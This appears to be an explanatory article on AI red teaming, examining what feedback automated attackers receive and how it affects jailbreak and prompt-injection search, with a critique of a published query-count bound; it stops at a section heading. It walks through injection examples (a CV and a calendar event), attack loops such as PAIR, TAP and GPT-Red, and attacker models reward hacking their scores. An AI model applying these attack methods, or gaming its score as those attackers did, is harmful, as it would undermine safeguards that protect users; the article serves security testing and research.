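# What feedback automated attackers should see when testing AI systems

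## What an automated attacker is and what it can be shown

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems by attacking them, a practice called red teaming. Automated attackers now do much of this work. These are programs, often language models, that write an input, send it to the system, read the result and write another. The target is the system under attack, including any filters around the model. Each attempt is a query, and most tests cap queries at some budget. Feedback is everything the attacker receives after a query. Testers can choose to show it only the word "failed", the target's reply, a page of criticism from a second model, or numbers from inside the target. Their choice affects which attacks the attacker finds, how many queries those attacks take, and whether testers can draw conclusions from them about attackers who would receive less feedback.

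### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. For example, a developer might tell an AI homework tutor to give hints but never answers. A pupil who phrases a question so that the tutor gives the answer anyway has jailbroken it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because the recruiter's instructions and the CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

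The pupil is the tutor's user and reads every reply, while the candidate never touches the recruiter's system and may learn nothing unless invited to an interview. The criteria for success also differ. Whether a reply counts as a jailbreak is often a matter of judgement, whereas an injection against an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) usually has to cause one particular action. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes this criterion as well defined but sparse. The agent must take the right action with exactly the right arguments, and an attempt that nearly succeeds counts the same as one that fails completely.

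### The loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most successful attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more inputs, scores them, selects the promising ones and updates whatever produces the next batch.

The attackers in the study carry out these four steps in different ways. The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts. In each round, it shows a few of them, with the feedback each received, to a language model that writes new variants, using up to 800 queries in total. The reinforcement-learning attack changes the attacker's weights. The attacker gets five tries at a case and sees the target's reply and a score after each, and training over many such sessions makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A gradient attack swaps individual tokens. More than 500 human contestants followed the same steps using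 a text box and a web page. All of these attacks are adaptive, meaning they adjust to the particular defence and to the results of earlier attempts, and between them they got past all 12 defences in the study.

The loop can also run inside a single working session of one model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker, which OpenAI trained. It writes a draft attack into a file and calls a tool that plants the draft in the target's input. The tool returns a record of what the target did, the likelihood of each token, and comments from judge models. The attacker edits the file and tries again until it submits a final version or runs out of time.

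### Kinds of feedback

A judge here is a model or classifier that scores whether a response counts as a successful attack. The table lists feedback roughly from least to most informative.

| Feedback | What arrives after an attempt | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No response of any kind | Somewhere to leave the input |
| Pass or fail | One bit: the attack worked or it did not | A view of the outcome, such as the inbox where a diverted email would land |
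| The target's text | The reply and, for an agent, perhaps its tool calls | An ordinary account |
| A numerical score | A grade, often from 1 to 10 | The target's text and a judge |
| A judge's comments | A written account of what went wrong | The target's text and a judge |
| Log-probabilities | The logarithm of the probability that the target gave to each token | A service that returns them, or the model's weights |
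| A filter's confidence | How strongly a detector suspects an attack | A copy of the filter, or a provider that passes its output on |
| Hidden reasoning | The target's working before it answers | Usually the developer's cooperation |
| Gradients | The direction in which small changes to the input most alter some chosen number | The model's weights |

Most of these rows have real examples. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) ranks its candidate injections by whether the agent that reads them carries out the planted task. Nasr and colleagues think this one bit of feedback is too little to guide a search, because an attacker with nothing else cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and is close to guessing at random. They gave their search attack the target's output, along with a critic model's written comments and grade from 1 to 10. The attacker in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable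 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) saw the target's text but not its probabilities or internal state. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) compares four settings: the answer alone, the answer with the target's reasoning, the answer with its logits (the raw numbers behind the probabilities), and all three together.

In several cases, a higher level in the table does not include all the lower ones.

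Scores and comments come from a judge outside the target. Anyone who can read the target's reply can pass it to their own judge, so this feedback requires no more access to the target than plain text does. A judge that reads only the reply adds an interpretation of it but no new evidence about the target. That interpretation helps the attacker if the judge is good and misleads it otherwise. If testers let the judge read material that outsiders never get, such as hidden reasoning, the comments carry privileged feedback to the attacker, even if the attacker sees only the comments.

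Gradients are computed from the target's internals and are exact, but they only measure how changes to the input affect a number the attacker has chosen as a stand-in for success. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried to make agents perform actions such as deleting files. Their gradient attack aimed for a sentence in which the agent agrees to delete the files. The exact command was the more natural target, but commands are long and one wrong character breaks them. A model can agree to delete the files and then not delete them, so reaching the chosen sentence doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds.

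A filter's confidence score gives an attacker information about the filter, but not about the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack both a detector's confidence score and its verdict, which makes sense when the attack has to get past the detector. The score alone would be a poor guide, because an input bland enough to bring it to zero may also have no effect on the model.

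An attacker with an ordinary account can get a rough version of the information in log-probabilities even from a service that returns only text, as Anthropic's does. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked text-only models by asking the target which of two candidate inputs came closer to the goal. Asking for a confidence rating out of 100 had failed. In a test on images, the answers clustered at 0, 5 and 95, which hid small improvements. Comparisons worked better. When Zhang and colleagues checked them against the model's logits, the target wrongly chose the new candidate only when the two were nearly equal, and wrongly choosing the old one only slowed the search.

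### Access levels

Papers usually describe attackers by their level of access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. A black-box attacker with logits sends inputs and receives the model's scores for all possible tokens. A black-box attacker with generation sees only the finished output.

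NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers of predictive systems, such as classifiers, by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Queries in this scheme may return either labels or confidences, so NIST's black box covers both of the black-box levels that Nasr and colleagues distinguish.

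Neither scheme determines what feedback an attacker gets. Contestants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues had no access to logits, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. Hofer and colleagues add the attacker's knowledge of the case as a separate axis. An attacker may know the user's exact task, or only that the target is some kind of email assistant. A test report that states only the access level doesn't tell readers what feedback the attacker saw or how much it knew about the case.

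### One failed attempt, five views

Suppose an assistant reads its user's calendar and can send invitations. The attacker controls only the description of a shared event, which is one of the places where GPT-Red plants its text. Its goal is to make the assistant invite a colleague, Dana, to a lunch that nobody asked for. The user asks what is scheduled for Thursday, and the assistant lists the day's events without sending an invitation.

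An attacker that gets only pass or fail feedback now sees "fail". The assistant may never have opened the event, or a filter may have removed the description. The assistant may also have read the text and ignored it, or tried to invite Dana and got her address wrong. The attacker has no way to distinguish these causes, but it can rule out this version and try something as different as possible.

The attacker can use the reply to narrow down why an attempt failed. Suppose the reply ends by noting that one event contains a request for an invitation, which the assistant has not acted on. Then the assistant read the event's description and took the request to be from someone other than the user. Moving the text to another event would probably waste a query, so the next attempt should change how the request is worded.

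If a judge is added, it might give the attempt 4 out of 10 and comment that the assistant mentioned the request, which it had not done the time before. The attacker can now rank its attempts, so it keeps this version and works from it. That may be a mistake, because the judge may have mistaken a sign of suspicion for progress, and the attacker can't tell this from the grade.

Log-probabilities can show an attacker progress that isn't visible in the reply text. Suppose two drafts of an attack get identical replies, but the probability that the assistant opens with a call to its invitation tool is 0.001 under the first draft and 0.02 under the second. In natural logarithms, that is a rise from −6.9 to −3.9. The attacker can change a few words at a time, keep each change that raises the number, and continue improving for a long time without seeing a single success.

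Gradients let the attacker estimate which changes are promising before it tries any. It picks a sentence for the reply to open with, such as a promise to send the invitation, and computes which replacement tokens in the description should make that sentence more likely. Then it tests the best candidates on the model. Hofer and colleagues ran this procedure for 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. The likely failure is that the assistant promises to send Dana's invitation but never sends it.

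### The search signal and the final check

An attacker's search signal is the part of the feedback that it optimises. The final check is a separate test of whether the attack really succeeded, and the attacker should not optimise it.

Hofer and colleagues separate the feedback that guides the attack from the final check of whether it succeeded. Their black-box attack, adapted from an earlier method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), uses feedback from a judge that reads the agent's first response and grades from 1 to 10 how far the agent seems to intend to carry out the planted task. The final check is ordinary code that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. The judge can reward partial progress, which the code cannot, but it is often wrong. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it missed none of the real successes, but only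 52.3% of the attempts it passed were successes. Since the search stops once the average grade clears a threshold, a failed attempt with a high grade can end it.

Attackers also learn to raise the signal without achieving the goal behind it, which is known as reward hacking. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make a model print a certain phrase and was free to choose the phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions, so the high score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to remove such cases. OpenAI's training set-up discards GPT-Red's trial queries, rewards only the final submission, and gives zero to any attack that breaks the rules of the test. Even a check in plain code can fail. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, an attacker model tried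 to get a ban on emoji and pictograms broken. It asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking code counted the characters as a violation.

A change in the search signal can affect a comparison without being noticed. The red-team study of Anthropic's models ran in two rounds. In the first, a separate model guided the TAP search. In the second, which covered only Fable 5.1, the attacker model graded its own attempts. The same panel of judges made the final decisions in both rounds, so "success" meant the same thing. But the search may have explored different branches, and the attacker model had also changed, so a difference in results between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may not be due to the target models.

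### What a success rate counts

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal within its budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%.

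In one published comparison, a jailbreak method that drew 392 responses per prompt had a reported success rate of 89%, while a rival that drew one response per prompt had a rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues reject the conclusion that the first method is better. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unaltered, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each and with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply passed the judge, even though the repeated attempts used no feedback. That is close to the 88% an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though that study used a different judge. Attributing a higher success rate to a kind of feedback therefore requires holding the number of attempts fixed.

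Definitions of "attack success rate" also vary. Hofer and colleagues use the term for an average over repeated runs, and separately report the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts succeeds. The second measure is closer to the definition above. Their best attack on GPT-5 scores 4.7% on the first measure and 30% on the second.

### Two purposes of a test

Some tests look for the worst flaw that exists. Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they allow their attackers a lot of computing power. They follow the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle of assuming that the adversary knows the design. NIST gives a similar reason for white-box tests. Attackers in these tests can be given feedback that no outsider would get, because once the final check confirms that an input works on the target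 as deployed, the flaw is real regardless of how the attacker found it.

Other tests estimate what a given outsider would achieve, and the feedback is part of what they measure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the attacker's goals, the standard of success, and the conditions of the attack, including the information available to the attacker. Changing the feedback therefore changes the probability being estimated. Wallace and colleagues concede that one of their tests gives higher success rates than real attackers would achieve, because it leaves out protections that surround the model in use. Feedback is another reason for caution, because they call their threat model realistic, yet someone who plants text in a stranger's calendar would hardly receive a full record of what the assistant did next, let alone the likelihood of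 each token. This is a reason not to treat GPT-Red's success rate as a forecast, but it is no objection to using GPT-Red for its main job, which is finding flaws for OpenAI to train against. A low success rate from an attacker that sees only pass or fail may be a fair estimate for outsiders with the same feedback, yet miss a serious flaw that anyone who sees a little more could exploit.

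## What theory says about feedback and the number of queries

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate inputs and knows that exactly one works, but not which one. If each query returns only pass or fail, the attacker has to try them one at a time, which takes about 500 queries on average. If the candidates are in a numbered list and the feedback also shows whether the working input is earlier or later in the list, the attacker can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining candidates with each query. It then finds the input within about 10 queries, because 2^10 is 1,024.

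Information theory measures this difference in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit when both answers were equally likely. Singling out one candidate among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and an answer that rules out half the candidates gives one bit. A pass-or-fail answer about a single candidate gives much less, because the attacker can nearly always predict it. The first such answer gives 0.011 bits on average. Later answers give more because fewer candidates remain, and the average over the whole search is about 0.02 bits per query.

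Mutual information extends the idea to noisy answers. If *T* is what the attacker wants to know and *Z* is what it sees, the mutual information *I*(*Z*;*T*) is the average amount by which seeing *Z* reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*. It is zero if *Z* and *T* are unrelated, and it equals the attacker's entire initial uncertainty if *Z* fully reveals *T*. For example, if *T* is a fair coin toss and *Z* is an answer that is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

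### The claimed bound

Kaneko and Baldwin apply this measure to attacks on language models. Their *T* is a "target property", such as whether an attack succeeds, and *Z* is everything the service shows after a query. They call *I*(*Z*;*T*) the number of bits leaked per query, and they claim that any attacker willing to fail with probability ε needs at least this many queries:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*(*Z*;*T*)

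If each query leaks half a bit and the tolerated failure rate is 1%, the formula gives 13.3, which rounds up to 14 queries. Doubling the leak halves the number, while cutting the tolerated failure rate to 0.01% doubles it. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an account from the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, recommends that developers use the formula as a budget, in which a service that shows more can compensate by allowing fewer queries.

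Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that attackers can reach this minimum with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose *T* is yes or no with equal odds. After each reply, the attacker divides the probability of that reply if *T* is yes by its probability if *T* is no, and adds the base-2 logarithm of the result to a running total. The attacker stops once the total is far enough from zero in either direction. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer moves the total up or down by log₂ 9, or 3.17. A 1% error rate requires a total at least 6.63 from zero, so the attacker stops after receiving three more of one answer than the other, which takes 3.7 queries on average.

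### The experiment

To test the formula, Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to jailbreak the models, extract system prompts (a developer's hidden instructions to the model) and recover articles that they had made the models unlearn. They varied what the attacker saw across four settings, from the answer alone to the answer with both logits and reasoning. Every attack stopped at 2,000 queries.

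Two of the attack methods were adaptive. In one, a language model rewrote the request after each refusal, given the target's answer, reasoning or average logit. The other built a suffix one token at a time, keeping whichever token most raised the likelihood of acceptance words relative to refusal words. For comparison, a non-adaptive attack repeatedly paraphrased the request, regardless of the target's responses.

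Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Seeing the logits cut that to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. MBZUAI gives the first figure as "thousands", but the cap on queries allowed no more than two thousand.

Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. If queries fall in inverse proportion to the leak, the points lie on a line with slope −1. The average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack, which showed little relationship or a slightly positive one. Kaneko and Baldwin describe all the adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, but their table has one exception, a regression for DeepSeek-R1 with a p-value of 0.039. Chance alone would produce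 about one such result in 21 regressions.

### What the mathematics supports

The formula fails even in a very simple case. Suppose *T* is yes or no with equal odds, and the service reveals it plainly in every reply. Each reply carries one bit, so the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% error rate, but one query reveals *T* with no chance of error. As the error rate ε approaches zero, the formula's minimum grows without limit, even though one query is still enough.

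The supposed minimum number of queries is too high even when answers are noisy. If answers are wrong one time in ten, it is 13 queries for a 1% error rate, but an attacker that asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong less than 0.9% of the time. The sequential test that Kaneko and Baldwin use to show that attackers can reach the minimum also needs well under that number of queries.

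The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how reliable a guess about *T* can be when some uncertainty remains. Their intermediate steps imply that *N* × *I* ≥ *H*(*T*) − log₂(1/ε), where *H*(*T*) is the initial uncertainty about *T*, but they conclude that *N* × *I* ≥ log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no *T*, *H*(*T*) is at most one bit, so at 1% error the right-hand side of the correct inequality is negative and rules nothing out.

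For a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, Fano's inequality gives *N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) / *I*. Here *N* is the number of queries, *I* is the information each query gives in bits, ε is the tolerated probability of error, and *h*(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. At 1% error the numerator is 0.92, so the attacker needs at least one query if the feedback is always correct and at least two if it is wrong one time in ten. The bound is valid but weak, because it never exceeds 1/*I* however small the tolerated error.

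When answers are noisy, the number of queries needed does grow with the logarithm of 1/ε, because each additional answer in the lead in the sequential test makes the odds nine times better. The right divisor for that logarithm, however, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the replies are distributed when *T* is yes and when it is no. Kaneko and Baldwin treat this divergence as mutual information up to a factor of two, and in their appendix they call it mutual information. But in the example here the divergence is 2.54 bits and the mutual information is 0.53. For a plain answer the divergence is infinite, so one query settles the question.

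The theory does better when *T* is one of many possibilities. For *K* equally likely secrets, and replies that are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, Fano's inequality gives

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*(*Z*;*T*)

With 1,000 candidates, one bit per reply and a 1% error rate, this bound comes to 8.87, so an attacker needs at least nine queries, close to the 10 that the halving search uses. Lowering the error rate to 0.01% raises the bound only to 8.96, because it depends mostly on the size of the secret and very little on the tolerated error. Kaneko and Baldwin then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is valid only when log₂(1/ε) is smaller than the original numerator. At 0.01% error, log₂(1/ε) is 13.3, so their formula would require at least 14 queries, even though the halving search that opened this section needs only 10.

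Adaptive attackers cause a further difficulty, because the proof assumes that no query can reveal more, on average, than the best first query. Suppose a target reveals a 100-bit password to anyone who sends the right one of 16 phrases, and that some other query reveals which phrase is right. For an attacker that doesn't yet know the phrase, sending one reveals 6.6 bits on average, because it fails 15 times out of 16. At that rate, learning both the phrase and the password would take at least 16 queries. An adaptive attacker can do it in two, by asking for the phrase and then sending it. A sound bound has to use the largest leak possible given anything the attacker might already have learned, which is much harder to measure than an average over recorded replies.

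A developer who sets a rate limit using the published formula could therefore be badly wrong. MBZUAI also describes a sudden change, in which an attack needs many queries if nothing leaks and far fewer as soon as anything does. The formula contains no such jump, since it implies that an attack needs a thousand times as many queries with a leak of a thousandth of a bit as with a leak of one bit.

### What is the attacker trying to learn?

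Kaneko and Baldwin define *T* as the result of applying a fixed rule to the target's reply, either success or failure. The attacker sees the reply in all four settings, so if it also knows the rule, it knows *T*, and logits or reasoning can add no information about it. On that definition, the mutual information is the same in every setting. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that the extra signals add about half a bit per query.

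The estimator may be part of the explanation. The figures come from RoBERTa, a small language model, with extra layers trained to tell which signals go with success. It can pick up only part of the information, so it may do better when the same facts are presented in a more convenient form. The definition also fits poorly in two of the tasks. Whether an extracted system prompt counts as a success depends on its overlap with the real one, which the attacker cannot see, so the reply alone doesn't determine *T*. This second explanation doesn't apply to jailbreaks, where a classifier reads only the reply.

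The estimates are lower bounds on the leak, which MBZUAI describes as conservative. But underestimating what a service reveals is dangerous for its developer, because it makes attacks appear to need more queries than they do.

A better candidate for what logits reveal is how likely an input is to succeed next time, which an attacker can hardly judge from a single failure. The two drafts of a calendar injection described earlier drew identical replies, although the probability of the unwanted tool call was 0.001 under one and 0.02 under the other. An attacker that saw only replies would have to send the better draft about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once. Log-probabilities show the difference after one query each. A theory with an input's probability of success as its *T* could explain why logits help, but it would have to let *T* differ for every input, while the theorem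 has a single *T* that stays fixed for the whole attack. The preprint also assumes that *T* is drawn afresh with each query, in which case earlier replies would be no guide to later ones. The conference version drops that assumption but keeps the definition.

### What the slope measures

The slope near −1 is a real regularity in the data and needs some explanation even if the theorem is wrong. It can't show that the theorem is correct, because the error is in the numerator, and any constant divided by the leak produces the same slope, whether the constant is log₂(1/ε), the size of a secret or something else. A test of the numerator would vary the tolerated error or the number of possible secrets and measure how the query count changed.

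A slope close to this one can arise even when the attacker learns nothing from the replies. An attacker that guesses blindly and succeeds with probability *p* on each try needs 1/*p* queries on average, and the uncertainty about whether each try will succeed is *h*(*p*). If *p* is 0.1%, that means 1,000 queries at 0.011 bits each, and if *p* is 3%, it means 33 queries at 0.19 bits each. The slope between those points is about −1.2, and the numbers of queries are also similar to the measured ones.

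The non-adaptive results suggest that the estimated leak is not only a disguised success rate. If it were, the paraphrasing attack should have shown a steep slope too, and it didn't. The results also ease a concern about how the reasoning was produced. The researchers told most of the targets to think step by step, which may change how a model behaves as well as what the attacker sees. If that had made the targets much easier to break, blind paraphrasing should have benefited too. However, the contrast between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks is a weak test of the theory. An attacker that ignores logits cannot gain from them, so its query count stays the same while the estimated leak rises, and the slope has to flatten.

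Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the targets' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries. They conclude that diverse output leaks more. If the attacker were trying to learn a fixed fact, one would expect added randomness to slow it down by making the replies less clear. But randomness helps an attacker that is waiting for a lucky reply, as in the repeated-prompt test by Chouldechova and colleagues.

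### Searching for an input

In this experiment, system-prompt extraction attacks ask the target to print its prompt, and a successful attack gets the whole prompt in a single reply. The attacker uses the earlier queries to find a request that works. Inferring the prompt at half a bit per query would instead take more than 1,500 queries for a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which holds up to 780 bits. A theory of inference therefore doesn't describe how many queries these attacks need, even though extraction seems to suit it best because there is a secret to learn.

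A jailbreak may involve no secret. An attacker could know every rule the target follows and still have no input that gets past them, or could find such an input by chance without understanding why it works. One can still describe the search in bits by letting *T* be the set of inputs that work, as in the opening example, but the attacker needs to find only one member of *T*. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 candidates work. Identifying all ten takes 78 bits. Finding one takes far less, because *N* yes-or-no answers can lead an attacker to at most 2^*N* different final choices, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, so seven answers might be enough. With pass-or-fail feedback on one candidate at a time, the average is 91 tries. A bound on learning all of *T* is therefore little help in estimating the number of queries needed to find one working input, which depends heavily on how common such inputs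 are.

When the list of candidates is short, a plain score may be all the attacker needs. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats the choice among known jailbreaks as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the plays between trying new machines and returning to the best so far. The study covers 70 jailbreaks and 15 models, with about 12 million judged responses. On heavily safety-trained models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, the method raised success rates by around 40% over the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across models, often by settling on one that an attacker would not have picked first. It needs only a reward for each attempt because it chooses among 70 existing jailbreaks and doesn't have to create new ones.

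*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses searches over a much larger space, in which an agent looks for a good action and receives comments in words but doesn't see its actual reward. The paper doesn't discuss attacks, but the problem has a similar structure. Its main example is a hidden sequence of *L* steps with *S* options for each, and it shows how the difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the difficulty, ignoring constant factors, for three steps with ten options each, which again makes 1,000 possible sequences.

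| Feedback after each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Three steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | *S*^*L* | 1,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | *S* × *L* | 30 |
| Where it is and how to correct it | *L* | 3 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

Learning where the mistake is reduces the number of queries the most, because the agent can then fix one step at a time. How much this helps with attacks depends on whether an attacker can get parts of the attack right separately. This is possible to some degree for an injection that must reach the agent, pass a filter and produce a tool call with the right arguments. It may not be possible for the wording of a jailbreak, since changing one sentence can alter the effect of all the others. Giving an attacker the feedback in the lower rows of the table also requires already knowing an attack that works.

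Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from verbal feedback is no harder than learning from reward alone, provided that the feedback distinguishes good actions from bad at least as well as the reward would. The agent must be able to interpret the feedback, which must not systematically favour a false account of the problem. Judges of attacks can violate this last condition. The judge in Hofer and colleagues' test was wrong about nearly half the attempts it passed, and an attacker that trusts such a judge may do worse than one that sees only pass or fail. Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty can be infinite for problems that are trivial in practice, for instance when the feedback names the best action but leaves the other rewards unknown. It therefore doesn't give a minimum number of queries, and nobody can use it to guarantee that a target is safe for some number of queries.

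Two attackers can also use the same feedback very differently. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Battleship and Minesweeper with verbal feedback. In one version, the model formed a single hypothesis about the board and acted on it at once. In the other, it formed several hypotheses that fitted the feedback so far, proposed a move for each, and scored every move under every hypothesis. If one move was best under all of them, the model played it. Otherwise, it tried the most promising move. The second version collected more reward in both games, by a wide margin in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most. The number of queries measured in an experiment therefore depends on the attacker as well as the feedback, and rich feedback can appear worthless if the attacker uses it poorly.

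### Gradients from scores and labels

Researchers who attacked image classifiers worked on a version of this question years earlier. They wanted small changes to a picture that would make a classifier mislabel it. If they had the model's weights, they could compute the gradient and follow it, but otherwise they had to estimate the gradient from queries.

When a classifier returns scores, an attacker can nudge the image in some direction and use the change in score to estimate the slope in that direction. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) points out that the attacker can manage with only the sign of each entry in the gradient, which shows whether to make the corresponding number in the image larger or smaller. The paper includes a lower bound for an idealised version, in which each query proposes a full set of signs and the reply gives the number that are wrong.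 An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 signs to find. Each reply is a count between zero and that number, so it carries at most 17.2 bits, and finding every sign takes at least about 8,750 queries. Real attacks can succeed with far fewer, because a rough estimate of the signs is enough to fool a classifier.

If the classifier returns only a label, nudging stops working, because a small change almost never alters the label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) instead measures how far one must move in a given direction before the label changes. The attacker can find that distance by binary search, and unlike the label it varies smoothly as the direction changes, so it can serve as a score. Each distance takes several queries to find. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) found that estimating gradients still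 used up most of the queries in label-only attacks. One way to use fewer queries is to search a much smaller set of changes, as in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which describes itself as the first study of label-only attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries.

In this line of work, hiding the scores slows an attack but does not make it impossible. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. It also proves that an attack needs a minimum number of queries, which depends on how varied the classifier's possible decision boundaries are. Some ways of training a classifier therefore make attacks on it inherently require more queries.

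An attacker working with text can't make very small changes to the input, only swap one token for another, but still needs extra queries to estimate a hidden number. When Kaneko and Baldwin ran their token-by-token attack without logits, they estimated the likelihoods by sampling replies from the target, whereas with logits they could read them directly. If each sampled reply counts as a query, some of the drop from a thousand queries to a hundred comes from no longer having to estimate those likelihoods.

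## Experiments that change only the feedback

To measure how much a kind of feedback helps an attacker, an experimenter has to change only the feedback and hold four things fixed: the attacker (its model, instructions and search method), the target (its version and the filters around it), the query budget, and the final check that decides which attacks succeeded. The check should also be separate from the search signal, so that reward hacking isn't counted as success.

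Few published comparisons meet all four conditions. Researchers who introduce a new attack usually change the search, the instructions and the feedback together, then compare the whole attack with older methods. Most of the evidence about feedback comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of their own method and keep the rest unchanged.

### PAIR and TAP

The usual baseline is PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model rates the reply from 1 to 10. The attacker then gets a message with the reply, the goal and the score. It writes a short note on what to improve, followed by a new prompt. PAIR typically runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each three rounds long.

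TAP, which Anay Mehrotra and colleagues published later that year, gives its attacker the same kind of feedback but searches a tree of prompts. In a typical set-up, the attacker writes four revisions of each surviving prompt per round. A judge first discards revisions that have drifted from the goal, so they use no queries to the target. The target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

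Comparing PAIR with TAP therefore reveals little about feedback, but it shows how much the search matters. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the same attacker model, judge model and 10-query limit. Averaged over five open models, TAP succeeded on 72.6% of requests and PAIR on 58.8%. The choice of attacker model can matter even more. Against Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the attacker Mixtral-8x7B with the weaker Vicuna-13B cut TAP's success rate from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%, which put PAIR ahead.

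Giving attacks equal query budgets can accidentally remove the feedback. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, ran 512 one-round conversations to give PAIR the same 512 queries as the other attacks, so no attempt could build on an earlier one. This version beat ordinary PAIR in 15 of 16 comparisons, but it also had more than five times as many attempts, so the result doesn't show that PAIR's feedback is useless.

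### Removing feedback during an attack

The cleanest test of feedback during an attack is in a prompt injection study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*. Their attacker plants text in the results of an agent's tool calls and has up to three chances per task. After a failed injection, it receives notice of the failure, the first 150 characters of its own text, and the first 200 characters of the agent's next visible action. It receives no score and none of the agent's private reasoning.

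The researchers froze the attacker and the target, Qwen3.5-9B, and used code to determine whether each attack had succeeded. They ran the same 1,187 cases under five conditions.

| What the attacker received | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.8% |
| Everything except the agent's response to earlier injections | 437 | 36.8% |
| History from a different task | 427 | 36.0% |
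| Everything except its own earlier injections | 425 | 35.8% |
| No history and no record of the agent's actions | 351 | 29.6% |

Removing everything lowered the attacker's success rate by 9.2 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the successes. Some of that loss probably has little to do with feedback. The record of the agent's actions also shows what the agent is working on, which helps the attacker with the first injection, before any feedback exists. The attacker had also trained with a history and may perform badly without one.

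The attacker did much better with history from a different task than with no history, even though that history contains no information about the case at hand. It may help because the attacker expects some history, or because the message about a failed attempt also includes an instruction to try something completely different. The correct history produced only 33 more successes than the wrong one, a gap of 2.8 points from a single run, with a standard error of about 2 points if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. Feedback about the particular case may therefore help only a little, at least for an attacker with three tries and a 200-character view of the result.

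### Changing the reward in training

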